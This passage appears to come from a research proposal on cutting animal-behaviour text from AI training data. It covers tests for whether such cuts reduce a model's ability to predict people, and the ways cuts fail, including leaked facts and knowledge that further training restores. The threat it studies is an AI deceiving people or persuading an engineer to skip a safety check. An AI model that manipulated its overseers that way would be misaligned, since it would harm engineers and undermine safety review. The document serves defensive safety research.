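None of those tasks directly concerns behaviour. If a model with the middle cut matched the uncut model on the Red List, it would show that the filter had spared ordinary conservation knowledge, but not that the model could plan a release. To test planning, researchers could use reports on animal translocations, giving the model a project's plan and asking what went wrong and what might have prevented it.

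In Uryu's results, the models named an average of 1.7 false threats per species and gave exactly the right list only 0.2% of the time. A test of conservation advice should therefore deduct points for bad suggestions, or a model could score well by suggesting everything. The models also did better on vertebrates than on invertebrates. Researchers should compare each cut model with the uncut one on the same species, so that they don't mistake this existing gap for an effect of the cut.

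Multiple-choice scores can be misleading. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on a test with four options per question, where guessing would score about 25%. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Small models may also be too weak to choose the right answer, but researchers can still measure the probability the models assign to it, as Glarou and Jaggi did.

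#### Testing how well each model predicts people

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, used a test that would suit this experiment. A model reads the transcript of a psychology experiment up to the point where a participant makes a choice, then gives a probability for each option. Its score for that choice is:

score = −ln(probability given to the option the person chose)

Lower scores are better. A model that gives each of two options a 50% chance scores 0.69, and one that gives an 80% chance to the option the person chose scores 0.22. Across the experiments in Psych-101, an ordinary language model averaged 0.58 and specialised psychological models averaged 0.56. After further training on other people's responses, the language model averaged 0.44.

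A newer collection, Psych-201, contains about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people, according to *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026). As the title suggests, later stages of training can change how closely a model matches people, so researchers should test all the models at the same stage.

Even small models can do well enough for differences between them to show. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* gives results for one choice task where guessing scores 0.69 and lower scores are better. A model with 0.1 billion parameters scored 0.53 and one with 14 billion scored 0.38. However, these models had trained on Psych-101, and a restricted model would not have. Researchers should therefore test each restricted model before and after training it on a small, fixed number of human responses. The second test would show whether having learned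 from animal research helps an AI once it begins to observe people.

The scores would give a direct estimate of entanglement:

entanglement = (full-cut score − no-cut score) / (full-cut score − score with psychology text)

Suppose the full-cut model scores 0.66, the no-cut model 0.64 and the model with psychology text 0.58, where lower is better. Animal behaviour research then provides 0.02 of the possible 0.08 improvement, or 25% of what a model would gain from having both animal research and psychology.

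Some of that improvement might have little to do with people. To find out, researchers could have the models predict the choices of a simple reinforcement learning program. If animal research improved those predictions as much as it improved predictions of people, the models would probably have learned a general rule about reward. Researchers should also search the training text for accounts of the experiments in the test. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critique of Binz and colleagues' model, argues that such scores mean little unless someone examines the training data carefully.

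Choosing between two buttons in a laboratory is very different from persuading an engineer to skip a safety check, so a second test should cover social behaviour. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) sets aside 15 social science studies in which a model has to predict how people in different experimental conditions will answer. A third test could measure the danger directly by having engineers review designs with known flaws and having each model predict which flaws the engineers would miss.

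The third test would need large models. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could keep track of what a character knows. Larger models did better only if they had also trained on a great deal of text. If small models failed to predict the engineers, that would therefore be weak evidence that a large one would fail too.

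#### Which results would favour each cut

| Result | Best choice |
|---|---|
| The no-cut and full-cut models predict people equally well at every size | No cut |
| The light cut makes predictions worse, and further cuts hardly matter | Light cut |
| The middle cut makes them clearly worse again, and the AI remains useful enough | Middle cut |
| The middle-cut model still knows a lot about vertebrate learning, while the vertebrate-cut model doesn't and predicts people less well | Vertebrate cut, or the middle cut with a better filter |
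| Only the full cut makes a clear difference | Full cut, or the middle cut with insect emotion also removed |

The tests may give different results. Choices in laboratory experiments depend heavily on the laws of learning, so scores on Psych-201 might fall most when the middle cut removes research on vertebrate learning. The engineer test might be more sensitive to the light cut, which removes research on theory of mind. A developer worried mainly about deception should give the engineer test more weight.

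The full-cut model might also predict people almost as well as the model with psychology text. Its knowledge of people would then have to come from somewhere else, such as computer science or the way scientists write. Removing animal behaviour would achieve little, so the developer should keep it and look for the actual source.

### Signs that a cut has failed

A filtered model may answer questions about removed subjects as readily as any others, which is a warning sign because the answers can be wrong. One of Rathi and Radford's models described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, and others gave coherent answers that were completely false. A reserve manager who asked such a model how to train monitor lizards could get a convincing plan that would kill the lizards. Developers can train a filtered model to decline these questions, but this works better with some filters than with others. After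 this training, Rathi and Radford's model with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many ordinary ones. The model with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

Facts can also survive in text that the filter missed. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English web pages. Similarly, a species account might mention in passing how a lizard reacts to strangers, and a pest-control leaflet might explain why rats distrust new bait. Shilov and colleagues found that filtering quickly became less effective when even a little of the target text slipped through. The developer could check for leftovers by asking a middle-cut model for details it could not deduce from anything else, such as how long a northern quoll remembers a bad meal.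 A correct answer would justify a search of the training text.

A filter that is too broad may delete ecology papers about counts, habitats or diet because they contain a few words associated with behaviour. The model would have a high compute penalty on ecology text that doesn't mention behaviour, and would do worse on it than the model that lost random biology papers. Reading a few hundred of the deleted papers should show which words caused these mistakes.

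A cut could remove the AI's knowledge of animals without affecting how well it predicts people. This failure is the easiest to overlook, because scores on the behaviour questions would fall sharply and the developer might conclude that the cut had worked. The developer needs the tests on human choices to find out whether the cut made the AI any safer.

Further training can also restore what a successful cut removed. Glarou and Jaggi's largest document-filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical text, roughly the length of a novel, to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The removal lasted much longer in O'Brien and colleagues' models, through as many as 300 million tokens. One possible reason is that O'Brien and colleagues tested factual knowledge, while a model can get better at predicting medical text partly by learning its style. Maiwald and colleagues restored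 nearly all of their largest model's lost performance for less than $80. Further training on permitted proteins alone also recovered part of its ability to predict how mutations affect viral proteins. Later training on farm records or conversations with users could similarly restore some of the removed knowledge of animal behaviour, even if nobody intended it.

Documents that people give the AI during use can have the same effect without changing the model. The developer should therefore repeat the tests on human choices after every round of further training, and again while the AI has access to the kind of reports a vet or reserve manager would give it.
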